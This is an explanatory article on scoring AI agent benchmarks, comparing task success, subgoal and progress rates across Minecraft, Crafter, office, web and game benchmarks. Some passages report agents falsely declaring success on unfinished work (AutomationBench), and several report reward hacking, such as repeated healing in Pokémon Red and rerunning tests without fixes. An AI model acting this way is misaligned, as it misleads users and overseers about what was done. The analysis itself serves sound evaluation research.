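CausalMACE always obtained wood and cobblestone. It obtained iron in 82.3% of attempts, gold in 70.6% and diamonds in 41.1%. Voyager, an earlier agent that the researchers reran, obtained them in 76.5%, 52.9% and 29.4%. All six percentages are consistent with 17 attempts per item. If there were 17, CausalMACE obtained diamonds seven times and Voyager five times, a difference that could easily be chance.

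*Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sorts 67 tasks into seven groups, mostly by material, and averages the task success rates in each group. Its agent completed 98.6% of attempts in the wood group, 92.4% in stone, 46.7% in iron, 11.6% in diamond and 8.5% in gold. Reporting each group separately shows where an agent starts to fail, while still giving no credit for unfinished work. A single average depends heavily on which groups it includes. The paper's overall figure of 22.3% leaves out wood and stone, and would be 43.2% with them.

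### Crafter's score

An ordinary average over milestones gives a common item such as wood as much weight as a rare one such as a diamond. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, proposed a different average for Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, including collecting coal, making a stone sword, eating a cow and waking up safely after sleeping. Each achievement counts at most once per run. The score is:

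score = exp([ln(1 + s₁) + ln(1 + s₂) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)] / 22) − 1

Here s is the percentage of runs, from 0 to 100, in which the agent unlocked a given achievement. The formula is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 22 values and takes the 22nd root. Without the 1, a single achievement at 0% would make the whole score zero.

Logarithms depend on ratios, so the same increase matters more when the starting value is low. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% doubles 1 + s from 1 to 2, while raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% increases 1 + s from 91 to 96, or about 5%. The table shows how each change affects the score of an agent that starts at 10.

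| Change | Effect on the ordinary average | Effect on Crafter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, from 0% to 1% of runs | +0.05 points | +0.35 points |
| Wood, from 90% to 95% of runs | +0.23 points | +0.03 points |

The ordinary average gives the improvement in wood five times as much weight as the first diamonds, while Crafter's score gives the diamonds about 13 times as much weight as the wood. Hafner's reason is that collecting a diamond occasionally is a meaningful advance, while collecting wood slightly more often is not.

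The choice of average changed which of two learning algorithms ranked higher in the original tests. Rainbow had the higher ordinary average, 23.5% against 21.1% for PPO, because it was better at easy achievements such as collecting saplings. But PPO had the higher Crafter score, 4.6% against 4.3%. It made a wooden pickaxe in 21.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for Rainbow, and it occasionally collected coal, which Rainbow never did. Hafner notes as a drawback that the agents aren't directly trained to maximise the score, because their reward counts each new achievement equally.

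Crafter's score is a form of geometric mean, taken over the percentage of runs that unlock each achievement, so it can't be calculated for a single run. It is a different measure from the subgoal success rate and the task success rate, but it always lies between them if task success means unlocking all 22 achievements in one run. It can't be below the task success rate, because a complete run adds to every achievement's percentage. It can't be above the subgoal success rate, which is the ordinary average of those percentages, because a geometric mean is never above the ordinary average. Five human experts played 100 games for the Crafter paper. They unlocked everything in 5% of games, their ordinary average was 63.2%, and their Crafter score was 50.5%.

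The best agent in 2021, DreamerV2, scored 10.0%. Agents had one million steps to learn the game, and the percentages covered all the runs in that period, including the early ones, when the agents still played badly. No agent learned to make iron tools within the limit.

Newer agents get much further, but under different conditions. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) used Craftax-Classic, a later version of the game with the same 22 achievements. In its system, a language model writes small programs that define skills and reward an agent for learning them. After 100 million steps, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 94.7% of attempts and collected a diamond in 16.0%. The ordinary average of its success rates across all achievements was 67.2%. Putting its averaged success rates into Crafter's formula gives a much lower score, about 36%, mainly because the agent never placed a stone,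 ate a plant or woke up safely. That score shouldn't be ranked against DreamerV2's 10.0%, because the newer agent had 100 times as much training, its percentages come from tests after training, and the researchers told it which skill to attempt.

The full version of Craftax adds dungeons and many more achievements. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues wrote in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (May 2026) that no existing method had solved this version.

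### Milestones in a required order

Bornemann and colleagues also used the full version of Craftax for a crafting benchmark with five milestones, which the agent must reach in order. The benchmark puts the iron pickaxe before the iron sword, although both need the same materials and a player could make either first. Because the order is fixed, the success rate for the last milestone is also the task success rate.

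The table compares their agent with one that learned from the game's own rewards and then trained further on this benchmark. The last row uses Crafter's formula.

| | CODE-SHARP | Agent trained on the game's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Stone pickaxe | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| Iron pickaxe | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| Iron sword | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Iron armour (task success) | 34.9% | 12.2% |
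| Ordinary average | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| Geometric score | 66.5% | 58.1% |

CODE-SHARP leads on armour but trails on all three pickaxes, so the ordinary averages are almost equal. The geometric score gives the armour more weight and puts CODE-SHARP ahead by 8 points, but CODE-SHARP's confidence interval runs from 48% to 80% and contains the other agent's whole interval. The evidence on task success is stronger because the intervals, 21% to 49% and 11% to 14%, don't overlap.

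A third agent, trained only on this benchmark, made the first two pickaxes almost every time and never made anything from iron. Its ordinary average was 39.3% and its geometric score was 5.3%. A geometric score can therefore be close to zero even when an agent reliably completes the early part of a task.

### Inventory checks and event logs

The milestone scores described so far require a program to detect which items an agent has made. An inventory check shows what the agent is carrying at one moment, usually the end of the run. An event log records actions during the run, such as mining a block, crafting an item or picking one up.

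The two methods can give very different scores for the iron pickaxe. In the table below, the agent gathers exactly the materials it needs and leaves its crafting table and furnace where it used them. All scores are out of 11 milestones. The first log counts an item however the agent got it, while the second counts it only if the agent mined, crafted or smelted it.

| Run | Final inventory | Log of items obtained | Log of items mined or made | Has an iron pickaxe |
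|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops with ingots and sticks in hand | 4 | 10 | 10 | no |
| Makes the pickaxe by the usual route | 3 | 11 | 11 | yes |
| Finds ingots in a chest, then makes the pickaxe | 1 | 6 | 5 | yes |
| Finds the pickaxe in a chest | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Scoring subgoals from the final inventory misses items that the agent made and then used up. In the first run, the final inventory contains the wooden pickaxe, the stone pickaxe, two sticks and three ingots, which covers four milestones. If the agent then makes the iron pickaxe, it uses up the sticks and ingots, and only the three pickaxes remain. Its score drops from 36% to 27% just as it completes the task. An event log avoids this problem, as does Crafter, where an achievement stays unlocked for the rest of the run. A program can also check the inventory at every step and record the items it finds. For the item the user asked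 for, though, the final inventory is better evidence than the log, because the log would still show success if the agent made the pickaxe and then dropped it into lava.

An agent that finds three ingots can skip milestones such as cobblestone, a furnace and iron ore and still make the pickaxe. It completes the task but scores at most 6 of 11, while the agent that stopped one step short scores 10. A more detailed log wouldn't correct the score, because the skipped items never existed in that run. Designers could give full credit to any run that ends with the requested item, or count earlier milestones as met once the agent reaches a later one that normally depends on them.

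An inventory check for an ingot passes whether the agent smelted the ingot or found it. That is fine if the task is to get a pickaxe, but not if the benchmark is meant to test crafting. In Hafner and colleagues' tests, VPT obtained cobblestone in 6.9% of runs even though it never had a wooden pickaxe. They attribute such cases to items found in chests and to creepers, monsters whose explosions break blocks. The 6.9% is therefore not evidence that VPT could make a pickaxe and mine stone with it.

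If the task is to make four iron ingots and the agent makes three, it scores 0 of 1 when the batch is one subgoal and 3 of 4 when each ingot is a subgoal. Counting each ingot makes sense if three are useful to the user, but less so if they are for a recipe that needs all four. Milestone lists often ignore quantities, so an agent with one ingot and an agent with three have both reached the ingot milestone, although only the second has enough for an iron pickaxe.

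Inventory checks and event logs can both miscount what an agent has crafted. If an agent makes four ingots and uses three to craft a pickaxe, an inventory check counts only the one left. A log that adds up every ingot crafted can overcount, because Minecraft lets a player combine nine ingots into an iron block and turn the block back into nine ingots. The log would count those nine again, so an agent could raise its score by repeating the conversion.

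The check also has to specify whether extra items are allowed. In Matthews and colleagues' version of Craftax, having exactly four pieces of wood and having exactly five are separate goals. Exact amounts suit their purpose of training agents to reach any of several hundred goals on command. For an ordinary request to make four ingots, "at least four" is usually the better rule, since few users would mind an extra one.

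## What does partial credit show that task success does not?

Partial credit shows how far the failed runs got. This matters more as tasks get longer, because an agent can do almost every part correctly and still rarely complete a long task.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has K subgoals and an agent completes each with probability p, independently of the others. The subgoal success rate is p for a task of any length, but the task success rate is

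p × p × … × p = pᴷ

| Subgoal success rate (p) | Task success rate with 20 subgoals | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 1 subgoal |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3 subgoals |
| 90% | 12% | 6 subgoals |
| 95% | 36% | 13 subgoals |
| 99% | 82% | 68 subgoals |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 subgoals |

If the rows were successive versions of an agent, going from 70% to 80% per subgoal would raise task success by about 1 percentage point, while going from 90% to 99% would raise it by 70. Anyone who followed only the task success rate would see almost no progress and then a jump.

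In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A model with accuracy p per step completes tasks of about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps half the time, so raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes those tasks about ten times longer. They also had models look up numbers and add them in a single reply. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If accuracy per step is constant, those results correspond to 99.990% and 99.948% per step, a difference that a test of single steps would be very unlikely to detect.

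Real subgoals are rarely independent, though. An agent that averages 95% on tasks with 20 subgoals could have any task success rate from 0% to 95%. It would be 0% if every run missed exactly one subgoal, and 95% if 19 runs in 20 were perfect and the other completed no subgoals. In *TeamCraft*'s familiar building tasks, the smaller model had a subgoal success rate of 81%. If subgoals were independent, it would have finished 35% of five-block structures, the smallest in the set, and 19% of eight-block ones. It finished 42% overall, so its mistakes were probably concentrated in some of the runs. The power law is therefore a useful baseline but can't replace measuring both rates.

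### Sudden jumps in ability

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about language models in general. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's probability of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly with its size while an all-or-nothing score jumps. When the three researchers plotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

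A score that requires an exact match with a long answer works much like task success, because one wrong piece of text makes the whole answer wrong. But results can jump even when a task doesn't have many parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises gradually while the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold. The reported result goes from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold. This can happen within a single subgoal, so a subgoal success rate can also have artificial jumps.

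Several replies reported jumps that remained under continuous measures. Du and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) tested models at different stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which measures prediction error. All three improved sharply once training loss fell below a certain level. Each question has a single answer, so multiplying success rates over many parts can't explain this result.

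In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the results of addition models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token (piece of text) in each answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those where performance still jumps. It also criticises the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, because that test would not have counted scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successive models as emergence.

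The replies make it hard to argue that all sudden gains come from the metric, but they don't refute the warning about all-or-nothing scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. For agents, the practical test is the subgoal success rate over the same period. If it rose smoothly while task success jumped, the jump probably comes from scoring that requires every part to succeed. The jump may still matter a great deal to users, who often need the whole task done.

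### Does accuracy per step stay constant?

The power law assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a version of the law for task length measured in human working time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, doubling the length of a task squares its success probability. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for mathematical programming problems and notes that real models come close to it, even though many of these problems depend more on one insight than on a long chain of steps.

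Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on (2026, quoted in Zhao 2026). Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 20% chance. Across all runs, 10.5% fail at the first step. By the eleventh step, most runs of the hard tasks have already failed, so only about 3% of the remaining runs fail there. The overall failure rate has fallen by more than two thirds, although the rate within each task stayed the same.

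Studies that score each step separately can test the assumption directly. Zhao had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, work through chains of calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments found the same effect. In one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

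Longer input was the largest cause. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to calculate only the first 24 values, but its accuracy was 11.5 points lower when the prompt contained the numbers for 48 steps. The extra numbers added only 144 tokens.

Sinha and colleagues found another cause in a test where models received a list of words with a number for each, then kept a running total as new words arrived one per turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in over half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

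To find out why, they inserted wrong answers into the record of each model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long but correct record, but they also made more errors when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect. However, Zhao's models also reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't protect a model from every effect of length.

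Both studies rely mainly on artificial arithmetic, but they give good reason not to predict success on long tasks from accuracy on short ones. Zhao also proves that final outcomes alone usually can't show whether a lower success rate on long tasks arises because the added steps are difficult or because the early steps have become harder too. To distinguish these, a benchmark needs to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed intermediate point, on tasks that share their first steps.

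### Telling weak agents apart

When almost every run fails, task success rate is little help in judging which agent is better. Ma and colleagues introduced their progress rate partly for this reason. In their 2024 tests, Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b completed 3.9%, while their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Mistral made more progress in eight of the nine kinds of task. In four of the nine, neither model completed any tasks, so their success rates were both zero.

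Comparing the two rates also exposed a fault in CodeLlama-34b, which made more progress than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues found that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command in tasks that involved tools. Tracking progress by step also showed that most of the open-weight models stopped advancing after about six steps, while GPT-4 kept advancing for 30 in some environments.

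Ma and colleagues compared the progress rate with human judgement on 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task. Four people rated each run at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 for every kind of task. This is strong agreement, but the raters were among the paper's authors, who had also labelled the subgoals. Independent raters might have had different ideas about what counts as progress.

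### Where failed runs stop

In *AgentQuest*, Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) used progress rates to decide what to fix in an agent. They gave a GPT-4 agent 15 attempts at each of four kinds of task, with a limit of 60 steps. In Sudoku, it solved nothing and had a progress rate of 8%, so it was far from a solution. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, it solved 47% of the games and had a progress rate of 62%. Progress stalled after about 22 steps, when the agent began repeating old guesses. After the researchers changed the agent to stop the repetition, it solved 60%. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the agent needed more steps, and doubling the limit to 120 raised its success rate from 86% to 93%. With 15 attempts at each kind of task, these gains amount to two more Mastermind games and one more household task.

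The ALFWorld progress rate was 74%, lower than the success rate of 86%. The milestones were a sequence of actions, and the agent probably completed some tasks through a different sequence.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, count the steps that an agent takes after its last new subgoal in a failed run. For Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, these made up 13.8 of the 33.4 steps in an average run. Having the model check after every step whether it should stop cut the average run to 9.6 steps. Task success fell by about 2 points, from 23.1% to 20.9%, but progress fell by about 7, from 45.2% to 38.3%. The progress lost by stopping early was mostly on tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

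The 70-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern. Its task success fell by 6 points but its progress fell by only 2, which suggests that stopping early turned some successes into nearly complete runs.

### Near misses in ClawForge

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 362 office tasks in which someone has already done part of the work, sometimes wrongly. The agent manages a task board, calendar, email and files by typing up to 25 commands, one at a time. A generator builds each task from one of 17 scenarios by filling in details such as the city and date, then produces the starting state, the instruction, a reference solution and the checks. The checks inspect the final state and the changes the agent made, so the agent doesn't have to copy the reference solution.

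Lai and colleagues call the task success rate "strict accuracy". Their partial-credit score is a subgoal success rate with weighted checks. The values in the last column of the table come from the formula for F in the first section, on the assumption that a strict success has a partial-credit score of 100%.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Partial credit | Partial credit in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
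| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 78.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 74.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 80.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 82.4% | 70% |
| o3 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 78.8% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.9% | 74.0% | 59% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that many failures were near misses rather than early breakdowns. In one task, for example, the agent has to retire an outdated item on the board for a product release in Seattle, create a correct replacement and add a calendar event. Agents commonly retired the old item and stopped, or created the new one and left the old one in place. In another scenario, the agent has to finish interrupted work without recreating what already exists. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90% of these tasks and Kimi K2.5 in 17%. Success depended largely on whether the agent looked at the existing work first.

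The averages are weaker evidence of near misses than they appear. The published checks for a similar task in Berlin require that an existing item is still on the board, that the agent created a file and a calendar event, that it didn't add a duplicate item, and that its last command ran without an error. An agent that listed the items on the board and then stopped would pass three of these five checks. If the checks were weighted equally, it would score 60%, about the same as an average failed run. The paper names several kinds of failure, including early breakdown and stopping as if the work were done, but doesn't count the runs of each kind.

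Comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative, because both get the same credit for leaving things unchanged. On the 92 tasks that involve repairing outdated or incorrect work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 17.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex in 13.0%, a difference of four tasks. But Sonnet's failed runs earned 29% of the available credit on average, compared with 63% for Codex, so Codex evidently got much further before it failed. Sonnet's failed runs earned more credit on tasks that involve completing a whole workflow, where they averaged 81%.

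The distinction suggests different remedies. An agent that usually misses the last change might benefit from reviewing its work before it stops, while one that chooses the wrong item to repair needs help earlier in the task. Lai and colleagues did not repeat trials to measure random variation, so small differences in strict accuracy between neighbouring models in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

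### Subgoals, plans and tasks on the web

A failed web task may come from a bad plan or from a good plan that the agent couldn't carry out. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, separated these by giving agents plans based on experts' notes for 104 tasks on live websites. A plan had three subgoals on average, such as opening a park's page and then going to its ticket store. They used three measures:

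- Subgoal completion: the share of subgoals in the plans that the agent completed.
- Plan completion: the share of plans in which it completed every subgoal.
- Task success: the share of tasks in which the final result satisfied the original instruction.

Given the human plans, an agent based on GPT-5 nano completed 38.5% of them and 36.4% of the tasks. Since the plans were sound, most of these failures must have come from carrying them out. The agent's recorded actions support this. About a third changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. Under the power law, an agent that completes 73% of subgoals would complete about 38.5% of three-part plans, so this agent need not have been bad at individual subgoals.

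Subgoal completion is harder to compare when agents write their own plans. Plans that GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary language had 5.5 subgoals on average, nearly twice as many as the human plans, and 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plans. An agent could raise its score by adding easy subgoals. After a first attempt, the researchers let the agent revise its plan once. The new plans matched the human ones less closely, yet the agent completed more of their subgoals. Task success also rose, and because the instruction had stayed the same, this was a real improvement.

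A language model made all the verdicts in this study. Aghzal and colleagues judged samples themselves and agreed with the model on 41 of 50 subgoal verdicts and 43 of 50 final verdicts. With that many disagreements, the 2-point difference between plan completion and task success is too small to interpret.

### Errors in the checks

Requiring every check to pass also magnifies errors in the checks. Suppose a task has 27 checks and each wrongly fails 1% of correct work, independently of the others. A perfect run passes all of them with probability 0.99²⁷, or 76%, so the benchmark records about 24% of perfect runs as failures. The subgoal success rate for the same runs would be 99%. The table shows the share of perfect runs that count as failures under other assumptions.

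| Checks per task | Each wrongly fails 0.2% | Each wrongly fails 1% | Each wrongly fails 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 27 | 5% | 24% | 75% |

A bug can make a check reject a correct solution every time, in which case repeating the run won't help. If each task has 27 checks and each check has a 1% chance of having such a bug, about 24% of the tasks would be impossible to pass.

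Checks that wrongly pass failed subgoals distort strict success less than checks that wrongly fail completed ones, except when a run missed only one subgoal. If a check wrongly passes 5% of failed subgoals, a run that missed one subgoal has a 5% chance of counting as a success, and a run that missed two has a 0.25% chance.

Judge models can be much less reliable than the checks in these examples. Aghzal and colleagues found an agreement rate of 82%. If a judge had an 82% chance of giving the right verdict on each subgoal, a perfect run with three subgoals would get three passes only 55% of the time. Their sample is small, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. They don't report how many of the disagreements were cases where the judge marked correct work as failed.

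Recording the result of each check makes errors in the checks easier to find. If several strong agents pass every check in a task except the same one, that check is worth inspecting before concluding that the agents failed.

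## What does a subgoal success rate hide?

Even when every subgoal is checked correctly, a subgoal success rate can overstate what an agent achieved. An agent can meet some subgoals by doing nothing, and one missed subgoal can make all the others useless. The score also depends on how the designers divided the task into subgoals.

### Credit for staying alive

In *LOLPlay* (November 2026), the League of Legends benchmark, agents work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, and the game keeps running while the model thinks. The benchmark has 36 tasks with 82 subgoals. Two experienced players showed that all 36 tasks are possible. Three models attempted every task once at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 324 runs. The models completed the task in 40 runs (12.3%), and the subgoal success rate was 28.8%. In 108 of the 284 failed runs, the model met at least one subgoal.

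Of the 82 subgoals, 63 require progress, such as reaching a level or killing an opponent. The other 19 only require the agent to preserve a condition, such as staying alive or keeping half its mana (the resource that abilities use up). The table combines the three effort settings for each model.

| Model | Task success rate | Subgoal success rate | Progress subgoals met | Preserved conditions met |
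|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.2% | 37.2% | 72 of 189 (38%) | 29 of 57 (51%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.0% | 29.1% | 56 of 189 (30%) | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 2.8% | 20.1% | 16 of 189 (8%) | 43 of 57 (75%) |

DeepSeek made by far the least progress but preserved the most conditions, probably because an agent that stays away from fights rarely dies. In one task, agents must kill two opponents while dying at most once. No agent got a kill, but at all three effort settings DeepSeek scored 50% for staying within the death limit, while the two stronger models scored 0%.

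An agent that did nothing and preserved all 19 conditions would have a subgoal success rate of 20.2%, about the same as DeepSeek's. Its task success rate would be zero, because every task requires some progress.

The pattern is clearest in runs that hit the limit of 100 model responses. DeepSeek hit it in 55 runs at low and medium effort. Those runs met 5 of 93 progress subgoals and 23 of 30 preserved conditions. One run required the agent to reach level 5 with at most one death. The agent made 101 right-clicks and three other inputs and was still at level 1 near its own base when the run ended, but it scored 50% because it hadn't died.

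Preserved conditions are still requirements. Staying alive is hard for an agent that fights, and a user who asks for a kill without dying wants both. But averaging these conditions with progress subgoals can hide how little progress an agent made. The *LOLPlay* paper also lists the two kinds separately, and on progress alone DeepSeek's 8% is far below Astra's 38%. The same problem can affect office tasks. In the ClawForge example, an agent that only listed the items on a board would pass three of five checks.

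### One part that decides the value of the rest

Giving each subgoal equal credit assumes that they all matter about equally. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer. It finds the order, calculates the amount, writes an apology and logs the case, but never sends the money. It gets credit for four of five subgoals even though the customer hasn't been refunded.

Shepard and Salimans (2026) give no partial credit in *AutomationBench* because, they argue, businesses don't want partially completed workflows. The benchmark comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. The agent gets one instruction and must find the right functions among about 500 in 47 simulated applications, such as email, calendars and customer databases. Programs check whether the right data ended up in the right places. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 9.9% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.6% and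 GPT-5.4 7.6%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The tasks seem solvable, because even small models scored around 80–100% when the researchers added hints about which functions to call.

One of the tasks shows how partial credit could mislead. A Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap, and the agent has to look up the company's priority policy, mark the less important one as rescheduled, and post a summary with both ID numbers. Suppose there were six equally weighted checks:

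- The less important meeting is marked as rescheduled.
- The more important meeting is unchanged.
- There is a summary in the right channel.
- The summary names the right meeting as the one that stays.
- The summary includes the Zoom ID.
- The summary includes the calendar ID.

An agent that misread the policy and marked the wrong meeting would pass the third, fifth and sixth checks and score 50%. An agent that did nothing would pass only the second check and score 17%, although it would have caused less trouble.

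Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, argue by contrast that an agent shouldn't score zero if it detected, diagnosed and partly fixed a fault before time ran out. They deliberately cause faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and score how an agent responds. The agent earns 0.20 for noticing the fault in time, 0.30 for the right diagnosis, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no new problems.

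With these weights, an agent that diagnoses the fault but doesn't fix it scores 0.70. That seems reasonable if an engineer is about to take over, since finding the cause may be much of the work. But an agent that fixes the fault and causes a new one scores 0.80, and not every engineer would prefer that to a correct diagnosis with no damage.

Partial credit reflects real value when someone knows what is missing and can finish the job with less work than starting again, provided the half-finished state does no harm in the meantime. Suppose an agent answers 8 of 12 customer emails. If it reports which four are left, a colleague or a second agent can answer them. If it reports that it answered all 12, someone has to check them all or four customers never get a reply.

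Shepard and Salimans found that Opus declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Agents often processed only some items on a list, then summarised the work as if they had processed them all. These false claims are a good reason to refuse partial credit when automation runs unsupervised, but a weaker one when an engineer is following the incident and will check the result anyway.

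### Splitting an easy part in two

The subgoal success rate can rise without any change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a task has three subgoals: open the right spreadsheet, calculate a total and send a correct report. An agent meets them in 95%, 50% and 10% of runs, respectively. The table shows how the rate changes if the designers split one subgoal into two halves that the agent always meets or misses together.

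| List of subgoals | Calculation | Subgoal success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original three | (95 + 50 + 10) / 3 | 51.7% |
| Opening the spreadsheet split in two | (95 + 95 + 50 + 10) / 4 | 62.5% |
| Sending the report split in two | (95 + 50 + 10 + 10) / 4 | 41.3% |

The agent completes the same share of tasks in all three cases. In general, if a list has k subgoals with an average success rate of m, adding one with a success rate of q changes the average by (q − m) / (k + 1), so adding a subgoal that is easier than average raises the score.

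A *LOLPlay* task with the champion Ahri has six subgoals. One is to reach a certain level, another is to kill a certain number of minions and monsters, and the other four specify how many points to put into each of four abilities. GPT-6 Astra met five of the six at every effort setting and scored 83%. If the benchmark treated the four ability requirements as one subgoal, the same runs would have met two of three and scored 67%, whichever subgoal they missed.

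A finer list of subgoals can be useful because it shows more precisely where runs fail. But scores of 60% on one benchmark and 50% on another are weak evidence that the agent handles the first benchmark's tasks better, because rewriting either list could change its score.

### Training agents on subgoals

How designers divide a task matters even more when they use subgoals for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each run, and gradually becomes more likely to do what earned high rewards. If only complete success earns a reward, nearly every run of a hard task earns zero, and the agent has little to learn from. Rewarding subgoals solves this problem, but it trains the agent to complete subgoals, which may not be the same as finishing the task.

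Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that a run that misses the goal can score higher than one that reaches it by a different route from the reference solution. Suppose the reference solution has ten points, the last of which is the goal. A run that reaches the first nine and then fails scores 9, while a run that takes a shortcut past seven of them and reaches the goal scores 3. They fix this by counting a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it, so a run that reaches the goal always scores 10.

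They prove that the best strategy under this reward is also the best one for task success, provided that some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1. Without that condition, training can favour a strategy that never finishes the task. Suppose there are only two strategies, and the first always earns 8 points but never finishes. The second finishes in 60% of runs, earning 10 points each time, and earns 3 points in the rest, so it averages only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 points.

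*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) recounts the classic case of an agent that collected rewards without finishing, which happened in a boat race. The agent earned rewards for picking up items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle a small area and pick up the same items repeatedly. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers, and they describe agents trained by reinforcement learning as especially prone to exploiting their objectives.

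*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) documents a more recent case. The agent earned 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle, and smaller amounts for visiting new places. It also earned points for restoring its creatures' health, because healing helps a player to progress. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earned about 2.5 points, more than an event, and the agent could do this repeatedly. When it started with the creature Bulbasaur, it reached the first milestone in 94% of runs but never reached the second, which agents in the other main experiments reached in 53% to 93% of runs. Pleines and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent exploiting the healing reward.

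Rewards for exploration caused a similar problem. The agent reached no milestones without them, but when the researchers made them ten times larger, it did almost nothing but explore, avoiding battles to save time, and rarely beat the first major opponent.

Language-model agents can exploit subgoals too, especially when another model does the checking. In an example from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting code could earn the reward by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The researchers penalized such habits without adding a positive reward that an agent could also exploit.

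Still, training on subgoals often improves task success. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in a command line, with a reward equal to the number of checks it passed divided by 20. The model's success rate on the 89 tasks of a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier attempt that rewarded only complete success reached 47.2%, but it also began with a weaker model and used different training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

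The average reward in the main training run stopped rising after about 50 steps, while success on the benchmark kept improving, so the agent was getting better at finishing tasks without passing many more checks overall. In experiments with a smaller model, however, agents prolonged their attempts to pass more tests. Attempts didn't lengthen uncontrollably in the main training run, but the trained agent still used three times as many turns on the benchmark as before training.

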